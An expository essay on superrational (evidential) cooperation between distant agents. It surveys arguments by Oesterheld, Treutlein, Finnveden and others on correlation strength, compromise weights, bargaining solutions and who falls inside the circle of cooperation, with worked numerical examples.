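Distant agents are mostly not copies of us, so our decisions are probably only weak evidence about theirs. Oesterheld replies that there are enough distant agents to make up for this. He supposes that 99.99% of all agents do not correlate with us at all. If that still leaves a billion who do, and our cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

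He denies that this is a bet on a tiny chance of a huge reward. If a box contains a million balls and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident it has quite a few blue ones. Similarly, our cooperation would be good evidence that many more agents cooperate, though very weak evidence about any particular agent.

This works only if the billion decisions are mostly independent of one another, which is doubtful. If these agents correlate with us because they think as we do, they probably correlate with one another for the same reason. In the extreme case, there might be a 1% chance that our decision is correlated with those of all billion agents and a 99% chance that it is correlated with none. The average number of extra cooperators is still ten million, but the most likely number is zero. This doesn't matter to someone who always maximises the average, but it gives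 someone who distrusts long shots more reason to hesitate than the example of the balls suggests.

Our decisions might also correlate negatively with those of some agents, so that our cooperation makes theirs less likely. Oesterheld thinks there can't be many such agents, because learning that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would probably raise your estimate of how many others do. A few eccentrics may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but he does not expect evolution to produce many of them.

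There is also a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing, so three agents cannot all be opposites. More generally, let each of *n* agents' decisions count as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative, and it equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all the pairs, counting each pair twice. An individual variance is at most 1/4, so the average covariance between two agents is at least

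−1/(4(*n* − 1)).

For a billion agents, this lower limit is almost exactly zero, while the average covariance can be as high as 1/4. If every agent is equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's decision to cooperate can be evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among all the others, but of up to *n* − 1 more. Oesterheld takes this as a tentative reason to act as though positive correlations dominate. We could still be an exception, since the limit applies to the average agent, not to each one.

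An agent also would not gain by turning herself into someone who does the opposite of everyone else. If her decision did not already correlate with theirs, she could defect without changing herself. If it did, her decision to change herself would be evidence that they are doing the same.

### Agents who share our values

DiGiovanni's objection is about humans and early AI systems, but he thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. He supports it with a model of decision-making under which our decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share our values.

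This matters because when you decide to help other value systems, it is also evidence that agents with your own values are doing so, and they then do less for the aims you share. Suppose there are two value systems, yours and one other, with a billion correlated agents on each side. Every agent can produce either 1 unit of good for her own values or 3 units for the other side's. The effect of your deciding to help then depends on how much more likely it makes each group to help:

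| Rise among agents with your values | Rise among agents with the other values | Units your values lose | Units your values gain | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10 million | 30 million | +20 million |
| 3% | 1% | 30 million | 30 million | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 million | 30 million | −70 million |

With a thousand times as many agents on each side, every loss and gain would be a thousand times larger, but the last row would still show a loss. A large universe can therefore make up for correlations that are weak in general, but not for correlations that are much weaker with the agents you want to trade with than with agents who share your values. Exact copies are a particular problem for the argument because you probably have some in a large enough universe, they share your values, and they will certainly do what you do.

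Jim Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, makes a similar case, though he thinks DiGiovanni makes it better. He argues that two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. He imagines Alice, who wants to reduce suffering. She might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so even Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday may not correlate. He thinks an agent who meets all three conditions is much more likely to resemble Alice in other ways, including her values. He compares this to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which usually have a common origin.

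Buhler accepts that a few correlated agents might want different things, but he thinks the path that led them to reason just like Alice would be so unusual that she couldn't guess their values from what most superrational agents want. If she tried to help them, she would be more likely to waste her effort than to gain from trade. So he thinks she should act as if she had never heard of the argument.

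In 2017, Oesterheld considered a version of this objection, the view that people correlate only with near-copies of themselves. He was sceptical, because minds with almost any values and many ways of forming beliefs can use a decision theory such as evidential decision theory. Buhler could accept this and still say that sharing a decision theory is not enough. Oesterheld left open how far superrational agents would form clusters based on how strongly they correlate, and noted that the question matters especially if agents with the same values correlate most.

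A better reply is that a general decision may depend less on such details than a specific one. Two people can disagree about almost everything and still get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If Alice and the art lover both consider whether to commit to helping other value systems, they may reach the same answer by similar reasoning, even if their moods and evidence would lead them to different answers on most other questions. The argument therefore depends heavily on the general commitment that Nguyen and Aldred describe.

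A commenter on their list objected that intending to help a broad range of values doesn't ensure that you will do it later. Your future self will face a particular choice, and that decision may be evidence mainly about other agents facing the same choice, not about whether anyone made the earlier commitment. You could try to bind your future self, for example by spending time with people whose values differ from yours. But the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents are in a position like yours. The commenter was also wary of permanently changing their own values because of an argument they might later reject.

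Nobody has measured how much more strongly we correlate with agents who share our values than with agents who don't. Nguyen and Aldred's introduction, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, takes no position on which ratios between the two correlations are plausible, though Nguyen thinks our correlation with agents who have other values is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Hofstadter's experiment gives a small reason to doubt this. His players received the same letter, faced the same payoffs and all wanted money, and the question was very abstract. Even so, six cooperated and fourteen defected, and at least one of the six had tossed a coin to decide.

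## How much help each argument asks for

A weak correlation can still be reason enough to give help that takes very little from you. Most arguments for helping other value systems have a similar limit, so you can compare them by how large a sacrifice each one justifies. Here, the sacrifice is what you give up by your own standards, as a percentage of what similar help would be worth to you. At the fair, a club that organises gives up 10, and its rival's help is worth 12.5 to it, so the sacrifice is 80%. Telling a rival group about a grant deadline might be a sacrifice of 1%. Tomasik's heuristic favours help that takes a small sacrifice over help that takes a large one, but doesn't give a figure.

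A binding agreement justifies any help that takes less from the helper than it gives the other side, because both sides then come out ahead. Avoiding conflict is harder to measure this way, since what you get in return is peace. A side that would lose 10 by fighting should be willing to accept a settlement worth up to 10 less than it expects to win. Similarly, the members of a coalition can give a partner as much as it adds to their total without ending up worse off.

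### One correlated agent

Suppose helping someone takes *c* from you, her help would be worth *b* to you, and she faces the same choice. Let P(C|C) be the probability that she cooperates given that you do, and P(C|D) the probability that she cooperates given that you defect. In *Appendix*, a companion document to an essay on superrationality in one-time games, Alice weights her possible payoffs by probabilities of this kind. Here, cooperating is worth P(C|C) × *b* − *c* to you, and defecting is worth P(C|D) × *b*. You should therefore cooperate if

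*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

If each of you matches the other's choice 80% of the time, P(C|C) is 0.8 and P(C|D) is 0.2. The difference is 0.6, so her help has to be worth more than 5/3 times what you give up by helping her. At 60%, it has to be worth more than five times what you give up, and at 51%, more than fifty times.

If someone cooperates 80% of the time whatever you do, your decision is no evidence about hers. She is as likely to cooperate if you help her as if you don't, so no benefit from her cooperation is large enough to make helping her worthwhile on these grounds.

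At the fair, where the difference has to be more than 0.8, the two clubs would have to make the same choice more than 90% of the time, which is a lot to expect of rivals who have never discussed decision theory with each other.

Repetition led to the same figure because a club there also gives up a guaranteed 10 for a discounted 12.5. The 12.5 is discounted under repetition because the next fair may not happen, and under correlation because the other club might stay at its booth even if the first club helps, or might have helped even if the first club didn't.

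The two thresholds can differ. They are equal at the fair because a club loses 10 by organising, whatever its rival does. With the payoffs in Axelrod's tournaments, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Cooperation then requires δ to be at least 0.5 in a repeated game. In a one-time game between two players who match equally often whichever choice they make, it requires them to match more than 5/7 of the time. At 5/7, the probability that one player cooperates is about 0.43 higher when the other cooperates than when the other defects.

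When the sacrifice is the same whatever the other party does, the highest prices are:

| Reason for helping | Highest price it justifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | 100% | Any exchange that benefits both sides |
| Repeated dealings | δ | 90% if the next round counts 0.9 times as much |
| Reputation | *q*δ | 45% if, in addition, only half of your future partners hear about it |
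| Correlation with one agent | The difference between her two probabilities of cooperating | 60% if you match 80% of the time |

If a stranger's choice matches yours 51% of the time, superrationality justifies a sacrifice of only 2% of the benefit you would get from the stranger's help. So between two parties on Earth, it will often justify less help than an ordinary concern for reputation does.

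### Many agents, and no priority for your own values

The price rises sharply when many agents are perfectly correlated. Oesterheld imagines *n* agents with different values who all make the same decision. Each can produce *c* units of good for her own values, or *b* units for each of *k* others chosen at random. If everyone works for her own values, you get *c*. If everyone helps, *n* agents each choose *k* value systems, so yours comes up *k* times on average and you get *kb*. You should help if

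*kb* > *c*.

Suppose you can produce 10 units for your own values or 4 for each of three strangers. You get 10 if everyone keeps to her own values and an average of 12 if everyone helps, so you should help, even though you give up 2.5 times what each stranger gains.

If you can help only one stranger, you should do so whenever you can achieve even slightly more for her values than for your own. A utilitarian would make the same choice, but you make it for the sake of your own values.

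Oesterheld acknowledges that his assumptions are unrealistic. He assumes that all the agents face exactly the same decision, that helping one value system doesn't affect any other, and that one scale can measure everyone's benefits.

The number of agents cancels out of this calculation, so having more of them doesn't make up for weak correlations. Suppose your decision to help makes each of the others only one percentage point more likely to help. You can expect about *n*/100 more helpers, but each helps only *k* of the *n* value systems, so your values gain only about *kb*/100 on average. In the example with three strangers, you would give up 10 units for an average return of 0.12. Doubling the number of agents doubles both the number of extra helpers and the number of value systems they might choose.

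A large universe doesn't make up for weak correlations if everyone wants something different. It can if a helper can benefit a large share of all value systems at once, or if many agents share your values, because helping any of those agents furthers your values too.

### Agents who share your values

Having many allies also means your own values lose more when you help others, because your decision to help is evidence that some of those allies will turn to other aims too.

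Suppose there are two value systems. Besides you, *N* agents have your values, and your decision to help raises the probability that each of them helps by *s*. *M* agents have the other values, and your decision raises their probability of helping by *r*. Helping the other side is worthwhile if

*rMb* > (1 + *sN*)*c*.

The 1 stands for your own sacrifice. With no allies and one agent on the other side, this is the two-agent threshold again. With millions of allies, your own sacrifice hardly matters, and the condition is roughly

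*b*/*c* > (*s*/*r*) × (*N*/*M*).

Each correlation can now be tiny. The argument depends on how much more strongly you correlate with your allies than with the other side, and on how many agents each side has.

In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred give an example with more than two value systems. There are a million agents, and 10,000 of them, including you, have the same values. You are neutral about the values of the others. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what she values or $3 worth of what the million agents value, split equally among them. Your decision makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 percentage points more likely.

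If you keep your dollar, you can expect about 20 more dollars for your values from agents who share them, for a total of about $21. If you help, 1% of each helper's $3, or 3 cents, goes to your values. You can expect 990 more helpers among agents with other values, who contribute $29.70, and about 20 among agents who share yours, who contribute 60 cents. With your own 3 cents, the total is about $30.

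The result changes if you vary the size of the population or the correlations:

| Agents | Rise among agents with your values | Rise among the others | Your values get, if you keep | Your values get, if you help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | $21 | $30 |
| 1 million | 0.002 points | 0.001 points | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 1 billion | 0.002 points | 0.001 points | $201 | $303 |
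| 1 million | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | $41 | $31 |

In the second row, both correlations are a hundred times weaker, so your own dollar is most of what is at stake. The third row has a thousand times as many agents, which makes that dollar insignificant, and helping is better again. The fourth row returns to the original million agents, but you correlate four times as strongly with your allies as with everyone else. Adding more agents would not reverse the result in that row.

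For a large population, helping stops being worthwhile in this model once you correlate just over three times as strongly with your allies as with agents who have other values. The limit is close to three because a helper produces three times as much good as someone who keeps her dollar. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, the true ratio may well be above the limit.

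Having more allies can make helping more or less attractive, depending on the model, as Nguyen and Aldred note. In the example, if you help, you divide $3 equally among everyone, so the more people share your values, the more of the money goes to them. If they make up over a third of the population, your $3 does more for your values than keeping $1 would, even if nobody else's decision is correlated with yours. But if each side helps only the other, having more allies means more people working toward the other side's aims instead of yours.

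The other side has to gain as well, or its members have no reason to take part. With two value systems, the other side's members face the same condition with *N* and *M* swapped. Suppose helping is three times as productive as working for your own side, and everyone correlates equally with everyone. Both sides gain only if neither is more than three times as large as the other. If people correlate twice as strongly with their own side, neither can be more than one and a half times as large as the other.

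A larger side that would lose by helping full-time could still gain by helping less. Suppose it has four agents for each one on the other side, and everyone's decisions are equally correlated. If everyone helps full-time, the larger side gets back only three units for every four it gives up. If its members spend half their time helping, it gives up two units and still gets three, while the smaller side gives up one and gets six. Both sides then gain, but they have to agree on how much time is fair without communicating.

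### Sharing the cakes

Oesterheld illustrates this problem with cakes. You like vanilla twice as much as strawberry, and you have one cake of each kind. A second player likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla but has three vanilla cakes. A third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. You all know one another's tastes and think alike. Each of you may send a box of cake to each of the others, but you can't communicate, and you see what you have received only after sending your own.

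Let a strawberry cake be worth 1 point to you and a vanilla cake 2. For the second player, strawberry is worth 4 and vanilla 1, and for the third, each is worth 1. The players could share out the cakes in many ways, including these:

| Who gets what | You | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own cakes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| You get 1 strawberry and 2 vanilla, the second player 1 strawberry, the third 2 vanilla | 5 | 4 | 2 |
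| You get 2½ vanilla, the second player 1½ strawberry, the third ½ strawberry and 1½ vanilla | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| You get 2 vanilla, the second player 2 strawberry, the third 2 vanilla | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Oesterheld suggests the division in the second row, which everyone prefers to keeping their own cakes. The third row is better because the second player gains and nobody loses. She would prefer the fourth row to the third, but you would not. If you send her your strawberry cake, how much vanilla should that lead you to expect in return?

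The single compromise that Oesterheld wants everyone to adopt gives each party's values a weight and makes the weighted total as large as possible:

λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + λ₃*u*₃,

where *u*₁ is how good an outcome is by the first party's standards and λ₁ is the compromise weight on her values. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. If the parties and the joint plan all handle risk consistently, and the plan never ranks one prospect below another that nobody prefers to it, then the plan must amount to maximising a weighted total.

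Cooperators all have to use the same weights when they add up everyone's values. Suppose two agents can each produce either 10 units for themselves or 15 for the other. If each gives her own values double weight, she compares 20 with 15 and pursues her own aims, so both end up with 10. If both use equal weights, each helps the other and both get 15. Oesterheld was only moderately confident that biased weights always waste such gains, and he had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved that cooperators have to maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

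The proof doesn't determine which weights the agents should share, so it allows a plan in which every agent in the universe works only for your values.

### Comparing values on different scales

The effect of giving everyone a weight of 1, the seemingly obvious choice, depends on how you measure each person's values. If you multiply the second player's points by 100, strawberry is worth 400 to her and vanilla 100. She would make the same choices as before, since she still likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. But a plan that maximises total points now gives her all six cakes. People's choices between outcomes don't show which scale is right.

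You could instead set each person's worst possible outcome at 0 and their best at 1. Oesterheld objects that some people would lose by joining. If a beggar and a millionaire get equal weight on this scale, the millionaire spends about half her money on the beggar's aims and gets very little in return.

This scale can be unfair even to people with equal resources. Imagine someone who cares overwhelmingly about one outcome that is almost never possible. Every other outcome scores close to 0 for him. His partner divides all outcomes into good ones, which score 1, and bad ones, which score 0. Almost every decision can change her score a lot and his only slightly, so the joint plan nearly always favours her.

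Another method scales each party's scores so that they vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld thinks this is promising because, under certain assumptions, it gives every party the same voting power. Treutlein objects that it can still leave some parties worse off than if they had not compromised.

In the cake example, maximising a weighted total can fail under almost any scale. With the original points and equal weights, you get all the vanilla and the second player gets all the strawberry. The third player gets nothing, though he could have kept a cake by refusing to take part. Changing the weights only changes who gets nothing, unless two players' weighted values for a flavour are exactly equal. In that case, the total is the same however they share that flavour, so the weights don't determine the split.

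### Power and impartiality

In ordinary bargaining, the weight each side's values get depends partly on its power. In Tomasik's example of the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists, if each side is equally likely to win, the Nash bargaining solution gives the welfarists about 61 points and the ecologists about 63. Raising the welfarists' score by one more point would lower the ecologists' by about 1.2, so the solution in effect counts a welfarist point as worth about 1.2 ecologist points. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, that weight falls to about 0.7, because the welfarists are less able to fight for the same aims.

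Oesterheld argues for impartial weights instead. Favouring your own values is evidence that agents elsewhere are favouring theirs. He also suggests asking what weights you would choose if you didn't know which agent you were or what resources you had. From that position, equal weights seem reasonable.

He looks instead for weights that give every party the same expected gain from the compromise, because equal weights would drive the millionaire away. But equal gains may still leave some people with no reason to join, since one more supporter might add nothing to what a value system gets if it already has many supporters in the compromise. He therefore thinks the gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes.

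A value system with a thousand times the resources would therefore get far more of the gains, as it would in an ordinary trade, even though impartiality seemed to rule this out. The remaining difference is that you don't get better terms for being the one who decides.

Impartial weights also don't require you to divide your time equally among all value systems. Oesterheld points out that if you are very unsure what some distant agents want, their values will rarely change what you do, even if they carry a high weight. You may be much better at advancing your own values, too.

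### Choosing before you know your luck

A fair compromise can look unfair once people know more about their situation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two people will each get a pair of buttons tomorrow. One button sends a cake to the person who presses it, the other sends a 20% larger cake to the other person, and each person can press only one. All the cakes will be the same flavour, but neither person knows yet which flavour it will be. One person likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry.

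If a normal cake is worth 2 points to someone who prefers its flavour and 1 to someone who doesn't, their options are:

| Plan | Points if it is your favourite flavour | Points if it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends a cake to herself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends a cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send the cake to whoever prefers that flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Today, both would choose the last plan. Tomorrow they learn that the flavour is vanilla. The strawberry lover will now give away her cake and get nothing, so she would rather switch to the second plan. But if both are the kind of people who switch, they average 1.8 points instead of 2.2.

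An updateless agent would stick to the original plan. Updatelessness can therefore support helping in a case where no other argument here would, because the strawberry lover already knows they will get nothing in return. Oesterheld doubts that the weights would change much in practice. To know that a compromise across the whole multiverse was bad for you, you would need to know what decisions agents face in a great many other places.

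### Treutlein's bargaining model

Most of these examples assume that everyone knows what the others want, but Treutlein's model does not. Each player lives in a different universe and has a type, which covers her values and circumstances. She knows her own type and has beliefs about how likely each other player is to be of each type. Treutlein also assumes that the players' contributions add up, as they would for someone who wants as much happiness as possible across all universes, but not for someone who cares about the average.

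With a great many players, what you do for yourself in your own universe is negligible. A compromise then benefits you if the gains you expect from players of other types outweigh the losses you expect from players of your own type. With two types, let *p* be your probability that any other player belongs to the other type. If each of them would give you *b* by helping, and each player of your own type would stop producing *c* for you, the compromise is worthwhile if

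*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

At *p* = 1/2, helping only has to be slightly more productive than working for your own values. At *p* = 1/4 it has to be more than three times as productive, and at *p* = 1/10 more than nine times. Treutlein argues that *p* can also include doubts about whether others are similar enough to cooperate, so it can reflect how strongly you correlate with each type.

Diminishing returns make it easier to find something worth trading. In one of his examples, the value of spending on an aim is the square root of the resources it gets, so the first small amount given to a neglected aim achieves a lot. If both types have the same *p* and each player gives a share *x* of her resources to the other type's values, each type's expected value is proportional to

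(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*) + *p*√*x*.

The Nash bargaining solution makes this as large as possible, which happens when *x* = *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

| Probability that another player belongs to the other type | Share of resources given to the other type's values | Gain compared with no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As *p* falls, you expect to have fewer partners, and each partner gives you less. When *p* is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. The gain falls more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value is the logarithm of resources.

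Someone who fully accepts superrationality may still give her own values high priority. If she thinks that only one in ten of the relevant agents has different values, she should spend about 1% of her resources on those agents' values.

The model doesn't determine which compromise to choose. Treutlein shows that any outcome can be a stable pattern of correlated choices if it leaves some players better off, and nobody worse off, than if everyone pursued their own values. In such a pattern, each player does best by doing her part, given what she can infer from her choice about the others. A great many arrangements qualify, as in the folk theorem for repeated games.

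He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. One alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have obtained. In the example of the ecologists and welfarists, the two rules give nearly the same results, whether the race is even or the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning.

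What happens without a compromise matters much more. When the odds in the race changed, the change in this outcome, called the disagreement point, moved the compromise against the welfarists. Distant agents never negotiate, so they have no obvious disagreement point. It might be that everyone pursues their own values. But Treutlein also considers agents who choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining position, as people do when they make threats. Agents can't threaten each other across universes, but they might still take threats into account when working out what a bargain would look like. He shows that this can leave some of them worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values.

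Treutlein finds that, under the Nash solution, a group of agents can also sometimes do better by leaving to make a separate compromise. If contributions add up, and a group that leaves expects the worst response the others could reasonably choose, there is always some compromise that no group would want to leave. If the group instead expects the others to go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no such compromise. One reason is that two cooperating agents may produce something a third dislikes, which can leave her worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

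Agents may also disagree about how strongly they correlate. Finnveden therefore looks for a joint policy that each agent would expect to gain from, given its own beliefs about its influence on the others. He also wants the policy to share the gains fairly, and to either be a natural choice or still work if others choose a slightly different policy.

Even with a complete set of weights, each agent may not know how much to do. Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's puzzles, in which a trillionaire writes to 20 people who can't talk to one another and promises $1 billion to everyone who replies, but only if exactly five do. If they give everyone equal weight, they know that five should reply but not which five. Their best option is for each to reply with a probability of one quarter, which wins the money about 20% of the time. Distant agents would face a similar problem if, under some value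 system, a thing were worth doing once, somewhere, but not a second time.

Nobody can calculate these weights for the real universe. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), Gloor calls it "much too noisy and effortful" to consult a detailed model of the compromise for every decision. He suggests rules of thumb, such as helping other superrational cooperators considerably when this takes little sacrifice, which is almost exactly Tomasik's heuristic. Oesterheld lists a similar rule as the least demanding of several. One of his more demanding rules is to favour whichever prominent value system has the most at stake in your decision, even if it isn't yours.

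## Who should be helped, including those who cannot repay

The people whose values your decision affects most may be unable to do anything for you. Trade, truces and repeated dealings give you little reason to help them. Reputation can give you somewhat more, because others may care how you treat them. For example, a supermarket might stop selling eggs from caged hens, which can't repay it, because its customers care about hens. But the hens then get only the improvements that customers notice.

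Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation doesn't depend on getting anything back from the people you help. If you help someone who can't help you, that is evidence that others who reason as you do are doing the same. Some of them may be helping you, even though you can't help them.

### Circles and ladders

He starts with six people in a circle. Each can either give $5 to the next person or take $2 for herself, and they can't communicate. Nobody can give to the person she might receive from. If all six reason alike, they will make the same choice. Each gets $5 if they all give and $2 if they all take, so they should give. If their decisions are less closely related, giving is worthwhile when it makes it more than 40 percentage points more likely that the previous person gives too, since $2 is 40% of $5.

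Ordinary reciprocity could also keep the gifts going if the six played repeatedly and each copied what the previous person did last time. But someone who took the $2 would not suffer for it until five rounds later, after all the others had copied her in turn. For this to deter her, each round would have to matter to her at least 0.83 times as much as the one before, or 0.95 times in a circle of twenty. A single player who failed to copy would also break the chain. The superrational reason to give depends only on how your decision relates to the previous person's, so it is just as strong in a large circle.

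Nguyen and Aldred describe a similar circle of three in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. They conclude that if you generally help agents like yourself, you have more reason to expect help from whoever can give it, so you don't have to find that particular agent.

Oesterheld then turns the circle into a ladder. Each person can give $5 to the person below her or take $2 for herself. The person at the top has nobody above her, and the person at the bottom has nobody to give to. Even if the game were repeated, reciprocity would be impossible, because nothing a person does affects the person above her. But nobody knows which rung she is on. If there are 100 people and they all reason alike, each has a 99% chance of having someone above her, so giving is worth $4.95 on average and taking is worth $2.

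Your past and future selves form a ladder of this kind. You can save money for your seventy-year-old self, but that self can't do anything for you now. Someone who cares mainly about her present experiences could still have a reason to save, because being considerate to her later selves is evidence that her earlier selves were considerate to her.

### Knowing your place on the ladder

Now suppose everyone learns her position before she decides. No. 1 has nobody above her, so she takes the $2. No. 2 can predict this, so she knows she will get nothing from No. 1 whatever she does, and she takes the $2 too. No. 3 can predict what No. 2 will do, and so on down to No. 100. Similar reasoning stopped the Emacs and Vi clubs from cooperating when they knew which fair would be the last.

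No. 42 takes the money only because he has thought about what the 41 people above him will do. Oesterheld suggests that people in the middle might do better not to think about this and to assume that their neighbours will decide as they do. People who understand why they need this advice will find it difficult to follow.

Updateless people, who act on the policy they would have chosen before learning their positions, can avoid the problem. With 100 people on the ladder, they could have chosen among these plans:

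| Plan | No. 1 gets | No. 2 gets | Each of the others gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives | $0 | $5 | $5 | $4.95 |
| Everyone except No. 1 gives | $2 | $0 | $5 | $4.92 |
| Everyone takes | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |

They would choose the first plan. Excusing No. 1 would save her $2, but No. 2 would lose $5, and beforehand each person is equally likely to be either of them.

The plan requires No. 1 to give up $2 when she already knows that she will get nothing for it. Oesterheld accepts that she does better by defecting once she knows her position, unless she was already updateless or had committed herself earlier. This is a serious weakness if the ladder represents power, because the people at the top have the least to gain from the plan and nobody can make them follow it.

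### A strong civilisation meets a weak one

Oesterheld imagines that you lead a civilisation in a universe where most civilisations hide, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. You come across one that has weak defences and still suffers from diseases you could cure instantly. Your advisers recommend destroying it and using its resources. Oesterheld thinks you should refuse if your decision correlates strongly enough with those of other civilisations, because one of them may be as far above you as you are above this one.

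The correlation may not have to be very strong. Suppose the weak civilisation's resources are worth 1 to you and your own survival is worth 100. If there is a 10% chance that a stronger civilisation will find you, sparing the weak one is worthwhile if it makes the stronger one over 10 percentage points more likely to spare you. If you are certain that nobody is stronger, only updatelessness gives you a superrational reason for mercy.

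Civilisations might all be safer if they hide their power. If one hides, that is evidence that others do too, so none can be sure of being the strongest. If they all displayed their power, the strongest would know it had nothing to fear. Someone who runs a simulated world is like a strong civilisation, since she can do whatever she likes to the inhabitants and they can do almost nothing to her. But she may not know whether her own world is a simulation.

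Oesterheld also considers people who could never help you because you don't care about anything they can affect. Luca, for example, believes that a computer could never be conscious. He thinks there are universes that a computer could simulate, and that their inhabitants reason much as he does but feel nothing. Luca cares only about conscious experience, so nothing they do in their own universes matters to him. But some of them care about what happens in his, and he can further their aims while giving up very little. Oesterheld thinks he should, because doing so is evidence that agents he can't help will further his aims elsewhere.

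### Bargains between unequal partners

Finnveden works out when two sides with very different abilities can both gain from superrational cooperation. In one example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount of his own money. Each thinks that cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. If the plan is for Bob to send $2.33, each can expect to gain about 17 cents by cooperating.

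As long as one side can adjust how much it gives, the test for a worthwhile bargain is

*r*ₐ × *r*ᵦ × *e*ₐ × *e*ᵦ > 1,

where *r* is how much each side thinks its own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates, and *e* is how much good each can do the other for every unit it gives up. For Alice and Bob, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

Finnveden then imagines a paperclip maximiser that can make six staples with the resources it needs for one paperclip, and a distant staple maximiser that needs the same resources for either. If each raises the probability of the other's cooperation by only 10 percentage points, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so they can't make a bargain. But if there are a great many agents like each of them, and each agent's cooperation makes the others on its own side 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate, each side's *r* has to be divided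 by 0.2. This raises the product to 1.5, and a bargain becomes possible. The number of agents on each side doesn't affect whether a bargain is possible, because the two sides can agree on unequal terms.

A weak partner can therefore be worth helping if the strong one can do a lot of good while giving up little. But if one side can do nothing for the other, one of the numbers is zero, so the product is zero too. A completely powerless group can benefit only from an arrangement like the circle or the ladder, in which someone else rewards the helper.

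Finnveden also gives an example in which two players have reason to leave out a third. The first and second players each have a button that takes $1 from whoever presses it and $1 from the third player, and gives the other $3. If they both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player's button takes $1 from her and gives $1 to each of the others. If all three press, the group gains $3 in total, which they can share however they like. But the first two gain $4 between them without her help, so fully compensating her would leave them worse off. Finnveden expects them to leave her out, unless there is some wider reason to treat people fairly. The best she can hope for may be to press her button anyway and lose, say, $1.50 instead of $2.

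### The boundary

Oesterheld thinks you can safely exclude one group, agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Deciding not to help them is evidence that other superrational cooperators are making the same decision, but their decision won't affect you. Helping only those who can help you is riskier, because it suggests that stronger agents, whom you can't help, are following the same rule and leaving you out.

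Making an exception just for yourself also doesn't work. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who wants everyone except people named Dennis to cooperate. His reasons don't matter to the other players. If his decision is evidence about theirs, it suggests that they are making exceptions for themselves too, so that a player called Dana would exempt people named Dana.

The three-button game shows that two players can sometimes exclude a third without this worry, because each needs only the other's cooperation. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, the group worth helping may be even smaller.

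Superrationality therefore gives you no direct reason to help animals or young children, who don't reason in this way, or convinced causal decision theorists, who reject the argument. Oesterheld cares about all of them anyway. He treats their exclusion as an objection to Drescher's attempt to base morality on superrational cooperation, because ordinary moral concern for others doesn't depend on their views about decision theory.

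Many other adults may be outside the boundary too. Oesterheld cites an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which people played a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes learned the other player's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the other's choice. Superrationality could explain this pattern, because once you know the other player's choice, your own is no longer evidence about it. But the usual explanation is that people are irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that many reason superrationally in everyday life.

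An agent's decisions can correlate with yours to any degree, so the boundary is not sharp, and even Oesterheld's exclusion is somewhat risky. A much more intelligent civilisation might look at how people on Earth make decisions and conclude that none of us are superrational cooperators.

### Values that someone elsewhere may share

A hen can still benefit if a superrational cooperator far away wants hens, or creatures like them, not to suffer. You would then help the hen for the sake of that cooperator's values. Similarly, a causal decision theorist who wants to save a dying language gives you no superrational reason to help him, but a cooperator elsewhere who wants languages to survive might give you one.

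There is weak evidence that such cooperators exist. On LessWrong, a website where many people discuss decision theory, surveys found that about ten times as many people favoured taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem as favoured taking both. Oesterheld reports that members of this and related communities care much more about animals than the average Westerner does. But they are a small and unusual group on a single planet. Oesterheld is fairly confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying some other agents' preferences, though his example is innocent agents who can reciprocate, and hens cannot.

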